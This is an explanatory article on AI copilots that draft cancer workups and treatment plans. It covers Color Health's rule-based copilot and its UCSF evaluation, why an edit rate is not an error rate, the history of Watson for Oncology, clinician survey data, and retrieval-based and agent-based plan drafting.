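# AI copilots in cancer care: how clinicians review drafted plans, and whether the drafts reduce or hide errors

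## What a cancer copilot does and where it enters a patient's care

A cancer copilot is software that prepares clinical work for a doctor or nurse to accept, change or reject. It searches a patient's record, lists tests that seem to be missing, and drafts a set of tests or a treatment plan that no clinician has signed yet. It uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. Such a program can turn hundreds of pages of hospital notes into half a page of fluent prose, but any wrong fact in it will look just like the correct ones.

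Hospitals address this risk by keeping a clinician in the loop, which means that no output takes effect until a clinician has reviewed it. How well this protects patients depends on the quality of the review. A draft can prevent an error that a busy oncologist would have made alone, or introduce a new one. It can also make an error harder to notice, because a clinician reading a tidy draft has less reason to check the messy records behind it. For patients, it matters whether the clinician and copilot together make fewer errors than the clinician alone, and which of the remaining errors go unnoticed.

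### From biopsy to first treatment

Ruth Alder is an invented patient, aged 54. A mammogram at an imaging center near her home shows a 2.6-centimeter mass in her left breast. A radiologist takes a needle biopsy, and a pathologist finds invasive cancer. The pathologist also tests the tissue for three proteins that guide treatment. Two are the estrogen and progesterone receptors, through which hormones drive a tumor's growth. The third is HER2, a growth receptor that some tumors have in excess. Alder's tumor has both hormone receptors. Her HER2 result is "2+", which means equivocal, so the pathologist sends the tissue to an outside laboratory for a second test that counts copies of the HER2 gene to settle the result.

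The next step is the workup: the tests, scans and pathology that Alder's doctors need before they can choose a treatment. Panels of specialists weigh the evidence and write guidelines that recommend what to do for each type and stage of cancer, including what the workup should cover. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers, publishes one widely used set; the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) publish others. Alder needs an ultrasound of her armpit, a biopsy of any suspicious lymph node there, and the second HER2 test. She also needs a heart scan if she will receive drugs against HER2, because those drugs can weaken the heart. A workup gap is a recommended test that the record does not show as done.

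A copilot can help here by summarizing the record and flagging gaps in it. Color Health, an American company, built its copilot around flagging gaps. Neither task is trivial, because Alder's record is scattered. Pathology and CT reports often reach a practice by fax, and a physician then has to find and read them, according to Larry Bilbrey, who runs digital innovation at OneOncology, a network of community practices, in *Writing an AI Playbook for Oncology Practices* (2026). If the copilot finds no second HER2 report, the laboratory may never have run the test, or the faxed result may still be in a queue. Neither case means that the result was negative. Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network said at a conference panel that software that cannot find a biomarker should flag it as unknown and request it, as reported in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*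 (Gallagher, 2026).

Staging describes how far the cancer has spread, based on the size of the tumor, whether the lymph nodes contain cancer, and any sign of disease in distant organs. If the armpit biopsy finds cancer in one node, Alder's stage will still be incomplete until the second test comes back, because American staging of breast cancer also depends on the hormone receptors and HER2.

Her case then goes to a tumor board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists who agree on a recommendation. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of decision software for these meetings. It cites evidence that well-structured boards improve treatment choice and survival, and that a badly organized meeting may be worse for patients than no discussion. Heavy caseloads,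 tired members and missing information are part of the problem. When Dutch researchers compared a guideline program with board decisions at several hospitals, they could not assess some cases because the information was incomplete when the board met. A copilot can draft the plan and write the case summary for the meeting, and many people there will know Alder only through that summary.

Her first treatment depends on the pending HER2 result. If the gene test is positive, the usual course at her stage is chemotherapy with HER2-targeted drugs, then surgery. If it is negative, the surgeon may well operate first, with hormone therapy afterwards. Treatment for other cancers can also depend on a single pathology finding. Speakers at a meeting described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) discussed the case of a 34-year-old woman from Haiphong with rectal cancer. A revised report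 showed that her tumor lacked a working system for repairing DNA copying errors. That made immunotherapy an option and reopened the choice between local surgery, chemotherapy and transfer to a cancer hospital.

Finally, a copilot can draft requests for prior authorization, the advance approval that American insurers often require for expensive drugs and scans. It can draft them from the same record, so a request can repeat the same mistake. If an insurer approves surgery for a tumor mislabeled "HER2-negative", the approval is not an independent check of the label, because the insurer saw only what the copilot wrote.

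Suppose the copilot finds the "2+" but no further result, lists Alder as HER2-negative and proposes surgery first. If the board agrees, it makes a commission error, which means a clinician does the wrong thing because the software proposed it. Now suppose the draft has HER2 right but leaves the heart scan off its list of gaps, and nobody orders one before the drugs start. That is an omission error, which means a clinician leaves out something needed because the software did not mention it. The omission is harder to catch in review because the draft contains no sentence to disagree with. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence, contributes to both kinds of error, and researchers have measured it in trials with doctors. But the copilot might equally have put "second HER2 test: no result found" at the top of its list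 on the day Alder was referred, when everyone else had assumed that somebody was following it up.

### What a late or missing test costs

If Alder's doctors notice late that a test is missing, her treatment is delayed until the test is done. If they never notice, her treatment starts on time but may be the wrong one.

The most useful figures on the harm from delaying treatment come from *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020), a *BMJ* meta-analysis of 34 observational studies covering 1,272,681 patients and seven cancers. It reports a hazard ratio for each four weeks of delay, which is the death rate among patients who waited divided by the rate among comparable patients who did not. For breast cancer surgery, the ratio was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.13). The ratios ranged from 1.06 to 1.08 across the operations studied and from 1.01 to 1.28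 for drug treatment. The link between delay and mortality was statistically significant for 13 of 17 combinations of cancer and treatment. One exception was radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery, where the only good study gave a ratio of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09).

Hanna and colleagues assumed that the effect compounds, so that a delay of *d* weeks multiplies the death rate by 1.08^(*d*/4). An eight-week delay then raises the death rate by 17%, and a twelve-week delay by 26%. These increases are relative, so with the 12% baseline mortality they use for breast cancer, a four-week delay raises deaths per 100 patients from 12 to about 13, and a twelve-week delay raises them to about 15. Although the added risk for each patient is small, they project 6,100 extra deaths in the United States if every breast cancer patient in a single year waited twelve weeks longer for surgery.

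A newer analysis, *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* (Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues, 2025), puts the effect higher. It pooled 18 breast cancer studies and found hazard ratios for death from any cause of 1.12 at four weeks, 1.25 at eight and 1.39 at twelve. But the studies' four-week estimates vary widely, from 0.90 to 1.59, and one cohort of 420,792 patients shows no effect. All of this evidence is observational. Patients who wait longer may be sicker to begin with, which would exaggerate the harm, while patients who survive a long wait may have slower-growing tumors, which would hide some of it. The evidence looks solid enough to base policy on the direction of the effect, but not on its exact size. The interval from diagnosis to first treatment keeps lengthening in the United States and Germany, according to *Prolonged time to breast cancer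 surgery and the risk of metastasis*.

This evidence does not show that flagging gaps saves lives. Neither meta-analysis measured how much of the delay came from missing tests, as opposed to full operating rooms or patients who needed time to recover from something else. Hanna and colleagues also stress that patients should complete the appropriate investigations before starting treatment, so tests should not be skipped to save time. The narrower case for a copilot is that Alder loses less time if it flags her missing result in the first week instead of the fifth. But a false alarm can delay her treatment by leading to an MRI she does not need.

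### Watson for Oncology

Software that recommends cancer treatment is older than today's language models. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in the mid-2010s. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, and the program returned treatment options marked green (recommended), orange (alternative) or red (not recommended).

A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, determined the program's recommendations and their colors. The advice followed those doctors' preferences and did not draw on their patients' outcomes. In a session on bladder cancer that the reporters attended, three specialists had to color options that no trial had ever compared. One of them said, "You don't know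 if something should be in green without evidence," but they still assigned the colors.

Most of the research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which the software and a reference, usually a tumor board, recommend the same thing. Wu and colleagues found 26 such studies, with results from 23.2% to 95.83%. For breast cancer, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists 93% in India, 79% in China and between 70% and 76% in Thailand. In China, the disagreements were mainly about what patients could afford. Such variation between countries means that concordance measures, in good part, how closely local practice resembles practice in Manhattan. Even a high score would show only that the software can reproduce what doctors already do.

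In *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer*, Ross and Swetlitz describe how they obtained internal IBM files showing that the company had trained the system on hypothetical patients, and that the system had recommended unsafe treatments while IBM was promoting it around the world. Gizmodo reported that the files included two presentations from June and July 2017 in which Andrew Norden, then IBM's deputy health chief, called the product's suggestions "often inaccurate". Norden, a former executive by the time he spoke to STAT, told the publication that the product, like parachutes, had not needed a clinical trial before it was sold. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients had been harmed. IBM sold its Watson Health division in 2022.

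Nobody enters a present copilot's answers by hand, and language models can cope with the abbreviations and shorthand of real records. Such abbreviations and shorthand were the first major challenge for a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center, though its former leader told STAT that the showstopper was getting data on enough patients. The hospital shelved the project after spending $60 million, amid internal allegations of overspending, delays and mismanagement. Plans drafted by present copilots still reflect somebody's preferences where evidence is lacking, and developers still offer agreement with a tumor board as proof of quality. The absence of reported harm is not very reassuring either. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the STAT reporters watched Watson suggest a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. Doctors in that position can compare the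 suggestion with their own answer, but a doctor who sees the draft as soon as they open the case may not have one.

### Who uses these tools in late 2026

Assembling the record is now ordinary work for AI. Recommending treatment is less so, although the surveys draw the line badly.

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians of all specialties in January and February 2026. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% said they used AI to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Use for chart summaries rose from 12% to 28%, and 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis. The item closest to drafted treatment plans, at 30%, combines care plans with discharge instructions and progress notes, so it does not show how many doctors let software propose a therapy. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure which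 tools their practice offered.

There is less data on cancer care. The Association of Cancer Care Centers (ACCC) surveyed 168 staff at American cancer programs between May and August 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. ACCC's *The AI That's Already Here* reports that 55% were using tools their organizations had never approved. In focus groups, clinicians described summarizing patient histories before appointments and reviewing literature ahead of tumor boards. Four in five respondents worried that overreliance would weaken clinical judgment. An abstract from the same survey, *National perspectives on artificial intelligence use in cancer care*, reports that 52% of administrators thought they were likely to adopt or expand AI for treatment planning, compared with 34% of the people who deliver care. In a poll of oncologists by Mauro, *Survey Says AI Isn't Going Anywhere in Oncology,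 But Validity Concerns Remain*, only eight of 30 respondents (26.7%) used treatment decision support, a sample too small to generalize from.

On the panel that Gallagher covered in November 2026, Indurlal saw the clearest gains from AI in pulling scattered documents into a single chart. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology, who practices in a rural area and sees cancers she once rarely treated, compares an AI search tool's answers with what colleagues tell her. She would never let software place an order in her name. In *The Growing Role of AI in Cancer Care* (2026), Maurie Markman of City of Hope, a cancer center in California, says he wants AI to serve as a "curbside consult", the quick, informal question one doctor asks another, with an expert reviewing the answer. No AI tool is approved to determine how a patient with lung cancer should be treated, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's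 *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026). But in the same article, Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, describes AI as already useful for proposing management options in routine practice.

AI tools are moving further into clinical decision-making. Vaidya and Hughes (2026) report in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that Mayo Clinic's technology arm launched a tool in November 2026 that combines a patient's information with relevant clinical evidence during the visit, in more than 35 specialties. Smaller centers may be slower to adopt such tools because many cost more than they can afford, a concern that participants raised in ACCC's *The Evolving AI Landscape in Cancer Care*. Bilbrey, who evaluates these products for OneOncology, told the November panel that administrative work comes first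 and that he expects clinical decision support to grow substantially within two to three years.

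## How a copilot reads the record and flags missing tests

Color Health built its Cancer Copilot for the weeks between a diagnosis and the first visit to an oncologist. Ruth Alder's primary care doctor could use those weeks to order the armpit ultrasound and follow up on the second HER2 test, but few primary care doctors know everything an oncologist will want to see. Many patients therefore arrive with an incomplete workup and wait weeks longer for the remaining tests. The copilot can give a doctor who is not a cancer specialist a list of what is missing soon after the diagnosis.

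*Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works and how it performed on the records of 100 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Eight of the paper's authors worked for Color. In the software, a language model reads the records and an expert system determines which tests to recommend. Expert systems are an older form of AI that applies if-then rules written by specialists.

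### From guideline to rule

Developers prepare the guidelines before the copilot reads any patient's record. NCCN maintains nearly 90 of them and made more than 200 updates in a single year. They come as PDFs that can run to hundreds of pages, with much of the logic in flow charts that language models read badly. *Color Health*, a 2024 account by OpenAI, which supplied the models, describes a workaround in which GPT-4 Vision, a model that accepts images, wrote descriptions of screenshots of the charts. *LLMs in healthcare* (Al-Dajani, 2026) reports that for breast cancer, Color also drew on the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, and on UpToDate, a reference work for doctors.

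Another OpenAI model, o1, then translates the text into first-order logic, a formal notation that a computer can check. For each test that a guideline might recommend, the translation yields a list of the facts on which the recommendation depends and a formula that combines them. Color calls these facts clinical decision factors and phrases each one as a question, such as whether the patient is over 70. In simplified form, the rule for one genetic test looks like this:

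> Recommend multigene panel testing if (the patient has breast cancer) AND (the patient is younger than 65).

Experts review the rules before anyone uses them. Because the rules are in formal notation, software can help by searching for rules that contradict each other and situations no rule covers. The rules are also readable in English, so a doctor can correct one without asking a programmer to interpret the medicine. Al-Dajani and colleagues report that experts had to intervene less as Color moved from GPT-4 Turbo to o1, though they give no figures.

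A mistake at this stage can do more damage than a misread note, because it recurs for every patient the rule applies to. One question in the UCSF study was whether a breast cancer was "advanced disease (stage III)". The wording let the copilot answer yes for stage IV too, which did not fit how the rule used the answer.

When a guideline changes, the experts edit only the affected rules and save the result as a new version. A hospital can keep using the old version until it has trained its staff, and an auditor can judge last year's care by the rules that applied then.

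Hospitals can also add their own rules on top of the national ones. UCSF, for example, might put the NCCN guidelines at the bottom, ASCO's above them and its own on top. The copilot recommends tests from every layer, and where layers conflict it follows the highest one or shows the conflict to the clinician. But a higher rule may accidentally cancel part of a lower one. Suppose the national layer calls for a heart scan before anthracycline chemotherapy or HER2-targeted drugs, both of which can harm the heart. The hospital then adds a rule about which scan to use before anthracyclines. If the new rule replaces the whole of the old one, the copilot will no longer prompt Alder's doctors to order a scan before HER2-targeted drugs. Al-Dajani and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and propose keeping each set of rules small, for instance one per cancer. They leave automatic detection of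 these unintended changes to future versions.

### From record to workup list

When Alder's records arrive, the software gathers the visit notes, the PDFs and the coded fields from the hospital's system. The language model then answers every question with yes, no or unknown. It briefly explains each answer and cites the supporting sentences in the record.

The copilot should record Alder's HER2 status as unknown until her second result turns up. What it should do next depends on how its rules treat an unknown, which Al-Dajani and colleagues do not specify. If a rule counts unknown as no, the heart scan drops off Alder's list, because she does not yet qualify for the drugs that require it. If the rule treats the status as undecided, the scan can appear as a test she may need. Either approach could be reasonable, but a clinician reading the list should know which one the software uses.

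The answers also include no measure of confidence, so a "no" based on a clear sentence in a pathology report looks the same as one based on a vague phrase in a visit note. Al-Dajani and colleagues suggest adding confidence scores so that clinicians can check the doubtful answers first.

The clinician reviews the answers and corrects any that are wrong. The expert system then applies its rules to them. The same answers always produce the same recommendations, but the language model that reads the record may answer the same question differently on another run. The language model also writes a summary of why each test applies, and the copilot marks each test as complete or incomplete. The clinician reviews this list too, and can edit, add, move or remove items.

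### How a wrong age removes a genetic test

One patient in the UCSF study was 56 at diagnosis. The copilot had the date of birth but concluded that the patient was over 65, because the language model did the date arithmetic itself and such models were unreliable at it.

Suppose the copilot makes the same mistake with Alder, who is 54. It answers yes to "Does the patient have breast cancer?" and no to "Is the patient younger than 65?" The rule above requires both answers to be yes, so the error stops the copilot from recommending multigene panel testing. The test looks for inherited mutations, including those in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, and a positive result could change Alder's choice of surgery and alert her relatives to their own risk. Another rule might still recommend the test, for example if she had a family history of breast cancer. Otherwise the list will be wrong even though the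 expert system applied its rules correctly.

Alder's doctor could easily overlook that genetic testing is missing from that list. The doctor has a better chance of noticing the error in the earlier review, which shows the false answer about Alder's age with an explanation and the supporting text. This is a strength of the design, because it can turn an omission into a wrong statement that a clinician can see and correct. But that statement is one of about 89 the doctor has to review for a breast cancer patient.

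### The case for combining a language model with rules

Al-Dajani and colleagues compare their design with two simpler ones. A language model alone can process messy records, but its answers vary, its explanations can be plausible but wrong, and a change in the guidelines may require new training data. A purely rule-based program is predictable, but programmers have to translate medical knowledge into code, and someone has to enter each patient's details in a form the program accepts, as nurses and doctors did for Watson for Oncology.

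With the combined design, an engineer can trace a bad recommendation to a misread note, an ambiguous question or a faulty rule. Al-Dajani (2026), in *Expertise is what we want*, adds that narrow questions make mistakes easier to find and correct without retraining the model. For example, if the model gets a patient's age wrong, a few lines of ordinary code can calculate it from the dates instead. The study used models from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

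This is a good argument that the copilot is easy to repair, which matters because guidelines change so often, but a weaker argument that clinicians can easily check its output. A doctor can verify a "yes" by reading the cited sentence. Citations help least with finding missing tests, which is the copilot's main purpose, because a test that nobody performed leaves no sentence to cite. To confirm that Alder's second HER2 report is missing, her doctor has to search the record or trust that the software searched it properly.

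### The UCSF study

UCSF gave Color de-identified records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. The copilot processed each case twice, once with the records up to the day of diagnosis and once with everything up to the start of treatment. One primary care physician, who worked for Color and did not know the patients, reviewed the output and changed whatever seemed wrong. The researchers counted the changes and then checked which were justified.

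| | Decision factors | Workup items |
|---|---|---|
| Items the copilot produced | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Items the physician changed | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Valid corrections, as a share of all items | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Changes needed only because of the study's data format | 0.7% | none reported |
| Physician's mistaken changes | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Median review time, breast cancer | 5.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
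| Median review time, colon cancer | 2.3 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Wrong inferences accounted for 40.4% of the valid corrections to decision factors. For example, the copilot labeled a patient postmenopausal because she was over 50, although her record did not have enough evidence either way. Date errors accounted for another 36.6%, and ambiguous questions, such as the one about stage III disease, accounted for the remaining 23.0%.

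Dates were an even bigger problem in the workup lists, where they accounted for 47.2% of the valid corrections. Another 39.2% reflected the physician's clinical judgment, and 13.6% fixed wrong inferences about whether a patient needed a test or had already had it.

The physician changed 3.4% of workup items when the copilot had only the records up to diagnosis, and 5.6% when it had all the records up to treatment. The highest rate, 6.4%, was for colon cancer with the longer records. Al-Dajani and colleagues do not explain the difference. Longer records may have led to more changes because they contain more finished tests, which gives the copilot more chances to misjudge whether a test is complete.

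### Why an edit rate is not an error rate

Color describes the result as accuracy of more than 95%, based on the share of items the physician left unchanged, which was 97.9% for decision factors and 95.5% for workup items. The edit rate, the share of drafted items the reviewing clinician changes, equals the error rate only if the clinician changes every wrong item and no correct ones.

The study cannot show whether that happened. The physician saw the copilot's answers before making any decision, and no other doctor independently reviewed the same records to produce an answer key. The researchers analyzed only the items the physician changed, so they counted any wrong answer the physician accepted as accurate.

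If a share *e* of the workup items is wrong and the physician catches a share *d* of those errors, valid corrections make up *e* × *d* of all items. The study found 4.2%, so *e* = 4.2% / *d*. If the physician caught every error, 4.2% of the items were wrong. If the physician caught half, 8.4% were wrong and 4.2% remained after the review. If the physician caught a quarter, 16.8% were wrong and 12.6% remained.

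The workup list is more than 95% accurate by this measure only if the physician caught at least 84% of the errors. That is possible, but nobody measured it. The claim is safer for the decision factors because valid corrections made up only 1.3% of those items. Their accuracy would exceed 95% even if the physician had caught little more than a quarter of the errors.

About ten of the physician's 135 changes to workup items were mistakes, which the researchers found by reviewing the changes. A physician who sometimes changed a correct item probably also accepted some wrong ones. A second clinician could have estimated how many by checking a random sample of the unchanged items.

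One published example suggests that errors did get past the first review. The copilot recommended a PET-CT, a scan that can show whether cancer has spread, for a patient with colon cancer because of suspicious findings on an earlier CT. The physician removed the recommendation from the workup list, noting that the CT had shown no evidence of spread. But the physician had already reviewed the answers that led to the recommendation. If corrections fed into the rules as designed, the physician must have missed the wrong answer about the CT at the first review.

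Some corrections may also not have carried over from the first review to the second. The published percentages imply about 59 date corrections at each review, which might mean the physician had to correct the same wrong ages twice. The paper does not give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

Counting edits can also overstate how often the draft had an error that mattered. In another case, the copilot correctly recommended genetic testing but gave the patient's age as 62 instead of 55. The physician fixed the age, and this counted as a correction even though both ages are under 65. Many of the corrections based on clinical judgment also went against the guideline rules, so the copilot may have applied those rules as written.

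The line between judgment and error is not always clear. The copilot recommended a PET-CT for a breast cancer patient because it treated kidney failure and an enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had reached other organs. The physician removed the scan because neither condition came from the cancer. Al-Dajani and colleagues classify the change as clinical judgment, but the copilot's recommendation looks more like a wrong inference from the record.

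Accuracy per item can also make accuracy per patient look better than it is. The copilot produced about 15 workup items each time it processed a case. If the valid corrections had fallen at random, about 47% of the lists would have needed at least one. Al-Dajani and colleagues do not report the actual share, which may be lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases. They state that the correction rate is too high for the copilot to work without a clinician.

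The workup list can be incomplete as well as wrong. If the rules leave out a test, it does not appear among the 2,971 items, and the physician has to think of it unaided. The researchers could have checked for such omissions, at least roughly, by comparing the copilot's list on the day of diagnosis with the tests UCSF's doctors went on to order before treatment. They do not report such a comparison, or how many gaps the copilot found that the hospital had missed.

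*Reducing manual chart review in oncology*, published by Tempus, describes a similar system that flags departures from NCCN guidelines in lung cancer. Its developers validated it against hand-annotated records from 7,259 patients at eight institutions. Al-Dajani describes how Color's experts invented test patients for the company's own copilot and wrote the recommendations they expected for each. Color could check the copilot against these answers during development, but invented records are likely to be tidier than real ones.

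### How closely the physician could check

The review times give some idea of how thoroughly the physician checked the copilot's output. For each breast cancer case, the copilot produced about 89 decision factors, which the physician reviewed in a median of 5.2 minutes, or about 3.5 seconds each. For colon cancer, the physician reviewed 36 decision factors in 2.3 minutes, or about 3.8 seconds each. The physician spent more time per item on the workup lists, at eight or nine seconds.

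In 3.5 seconds, a physician can barely read one of the longer questions, such as whether imaging or a physical exam before surgery raised suspicion of cancer in the lymph nodes. That leaves no time to read the explanation, open the cited passage and look elsewhere in the record for contrary evidence, so the physician cannot have checked every answer against the source documents.

The review may still have been careful. Several questions may concern the same scan, and a doctor can pass quickly over the obvious answers to spend a minute on a difficult one. That is sensible if the dangerous errors look doubtful. But the copilot presents a wrong age the same way as a correct one, with no confidence score to show the doctor where to look. The short times are consistent with either an accurate draft that needed little checking or a less accurate one that was checked too little.

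### The company's claims and what followed

Color and OpenAI had published more striking figures before the UCSF study. In its 2024 account, OpenAI states that clinicians using the copilot identified four times as many missing labs, imaging, biopsy and pathology results as those without it, and needed an average of five minutes to analyze a patient's records and find the gaps. These figures came from a limited number of cases handled by Color's own clinicians. OpenAI does not report the number of cases or how the comparison group was chosen. It also does not report how many of the additional gaps were real, which matters because a copilot that flagged many unnecessary tests could also quadruple the count.

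Color's later claims about speed vary. Color Health's *AI for Cancer Care* advertises a reduction from two hours to ten minutes, with "validated accuracy" above 95%, while Al-Dajani (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, gives 11 minutes. In the UCSF study, the median times for the two reviews add up to 7.3 minutes for breast cancer and 4.4 minutes for colon cancer. The two-hour baseline is a larger problem, because Al-Dajani and colleagues cite anecdotal reports for the hours doctors usually spend and did not time anyone working without the copilot. The software may well save a lot of time, but the study does not measure how much.

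The company also describes the 95% figure in different ways. Color Health's *Partnerships* page calls it "concordance on real-world patient cases", although the study had no tumor board or other reference to compare the copilot with. *Color Health receives Newsweek AI Impact award* (Sanghvi, 2026) calls it accuracy on diagnostic recommendations. All these claims appear to rest on the same physician's decisions to leave items unchanged.

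Color also presented work on the system at ASCO's 2025 annual meeting. *Augmenting clinician workflow to enable delivery of guideline concordant cancer care* lists 11 authors, seven of whom disclosed owning stock in the company. Such ownership is common in research on commercial software and does not make the results wrong, but it adds to the case for an independent test.

According to OpenAI, UCSF originally planned to evaluate the copilot retrospectively, then begin a targeted rollout, and possibly use it for all new cancer cases at the center. *Enhancing Oncology with AI*, an article on HealthManagement.org, states that UCSF has integrated the system into its oncology workflows, but the evidence it cites is the same 100 old cases. Color's partnership page describes the copilot only as "tested with UCSF". Neither Color nor UCSF appears to have published a prospective study, which would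 follow new patients and show whether they complete their workups sooner or start treatment earlier.

Similar work on other cancers also relies on past records. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Prostate Cancer Guideline Interpretation Shows Scaling Feasibility* (2026) reports a retrospective chart review of software that applies NCCN's rules for genetic testing in prostate cancer. The researchers concluded that hospitals might be able to use the software at scale to increase testing rates.

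Color uses AI to support reviews in its own virtual clinic, which treats patients across the United States. Laraki (2026), Color's chief executive, writes in *The AI Revolution in Cancer* that the company's experts still review every case and that AI tools let them serve "orders of magnitude more patients" than before. Laraki does not report how long the experts spend on each case or how often they change the drafts.

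## How a treatment plan is drafted

The UCSF study tested Color's copilot on workup lists. Drafting a treatment plan is harder, because the software must choose among treatments that may all be reasonable, put them in order and fit them to one patient. Suppose Ruth Alder's second HER2 test is negative and her armpit biopsy finds no cancer. Her workup is now complete, and a copilot drafts her plan before the tumor board meets.

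### From facts to a drafted note

The copilot first writes a case summary, which says that the patient is 54 and has a 2.6-centimeter, HER2-negative tumor with both hormone receptors and no cancer in the lymph nodes. Doctors also leave out information at this step. *Demo*, a paper on Microsoft's software for summarizing tumor board cases, describes manually written summaries as "prone to omissions of critical information".

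In the next step, retrieval, the software looks up passages from guidelines or records and gives them to the model before it answers. To do this, it cuts the guidelines into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) gave their model the seven closest passages for each question. For Alder's summary, the software should find the pages on early, hormone-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer.

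The model chooses treatments from these and puts them in sequence. For Alder, a sensible draft would put surgery first, then a gene-activity test on the removed tumor to help decide whether to give chemotherapy, then radiotherapy if the surgeon has conserved the breast, and finally years of hormone therapy. *TumorBoard* (2026), a design for brain tumor care, includes a planner that ranks the options and lists what each requires beforehand.

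The copilot also has to check for contraindications, reasons to withhold an otherwise suitable treatment. Tamoxifen, a common hormone drug, raises the risk of blood clots, so an earlier clot would count against using it. Ordinary code handles fixed limits well. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which code compares radiation doses with the permitted limits and the language model only writes up the results. In end-to-end tests, the model's summaries always agreed with the code's results. But if the case summary leaves out a clot that Alder had ten years ago, the code cannot flag it.

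Finally, the copilot attaches its sources and writes the note in the format the hospital uses.

### A general model, a model with guidelines, and an agent

In the simplest design, a doctor gives a general model the case and asks for a plan. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports a test of this on 30 cases. The researchers ran each case three times, took the majority answer and compared it with German guidelines for treatment after surgery. The model agreed fully in 21 cases, deviated slightly in four and seriously in five. A model used this way relies on its training data, which may be out of date. Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for adding retrieval in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*.

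In *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology*, Dukes, Yost and colleagues (2026) compared three systems on 50 gynecologic cancer cases: GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 with retrieval from NCCN guidelines, and OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool that drew on medical literature but had no access to NCCN guidelines at the time. Three specialists scored the answers from −1 to +1, rewarding agreement with guidelines and penalizing hallucinations (fabricated statements). GPT-5 with the guidelines averaged 0.83, OpenEvidence 0.70 and GPT-5 alone 0.65. The last two did not differ significantly, so access to the guidelines seems to have mattered more than access to the wider literature.

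A larger comparison of the same three approaches used 216 written cases, covering leukemia, breast, gastrointestinal and gynecologic cancers, and cancer that had spread to the brain or spinal cord. Two oncologists scored the answers, and the guideline-anchored system again scored highest, with fewer hallucinations. Serious failures remained common in cases of gynecologic cancer and cancer that had spread to the brain, and the flawed answers were often fluently written. In breast cancer, the worst answers mostly misapplied the guidelines to the patient's biomarkers, the kind of mistake that would matter for Alder's HER2 result.

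Both comparisons somewhat favor the guideline-anchored system, because part of the score measures agreement with guidelines and only that system had access to them. The specialists in the 50-case study also agreed only modestly with one another, especially about hallucinations. Still, the direction of the results is plausible, and OpenEvidence added NCCN's guidelines in April 2026. Retrieval can also introduce failures, and Zhang (2026), studying cancers with a particular DNA-repair defect, concludes that performance and safety then depend on finding the right passages and on the quality of the library.

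An agent is a language model that selects steps and calls other programs to carry them out. HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers built in Heidelberg, is among the best documented. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, explain how it sorts a doctor's briefing into nine sections, restates the clinical question and then sends the case down one of three routes:

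- For standard cases, the model receives the entire treatment flowchart for the disease and records which branches it followed.
- For cases beyond the flowchart, the agent searches more than 2,000 past tumor board discussions for similar patients and adds published research.
- For cases with genetic results, it scores each mutation with a published point system and looks up treatments for those likely to drive the cancer.

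If a search finds no similar case and no relevant research, the software marks the draft as lacking that support.

Zoller and colleagues switched these parts on and off in 15 difficult cases, five per route. The plain model matched the tumor board in none, and the full agent matched it in 13. With flowcharts alone, the agent matched the board in all five standard cases but in only one of the five that went beyond the flowcharts. With past cases, literature and the restated question, it matched the board in four of those five. A flowchart may have no branch left for a patient whose leukemia has returned after several treatments, so it makes sense that past cases help there. The plain model's score of zero is partly due to a strict scoring threshold. In a test with 15 cases per disease group and a different scoring method, the plain model got a median of 3.5 to 7.5 right, compared with 11.5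 to 12.75 for the agent.

At a second hospital, in Munich, the agent agreed with the tumor board in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%). In a one-month trial in Heidelberg, the agent drafted plans that the board did not see, and it agreed with the board in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%). Reviewers found hallucinations in two of 664 cases. About half of the disagreements involved a different regimen that guidelines also support, so the agreement rate may understate the quality of the drafts. But a draft needed eight of ten points to count as agreement, and the choice of drugs was worth four, so a draft could lose half the points for drugs and still pass.

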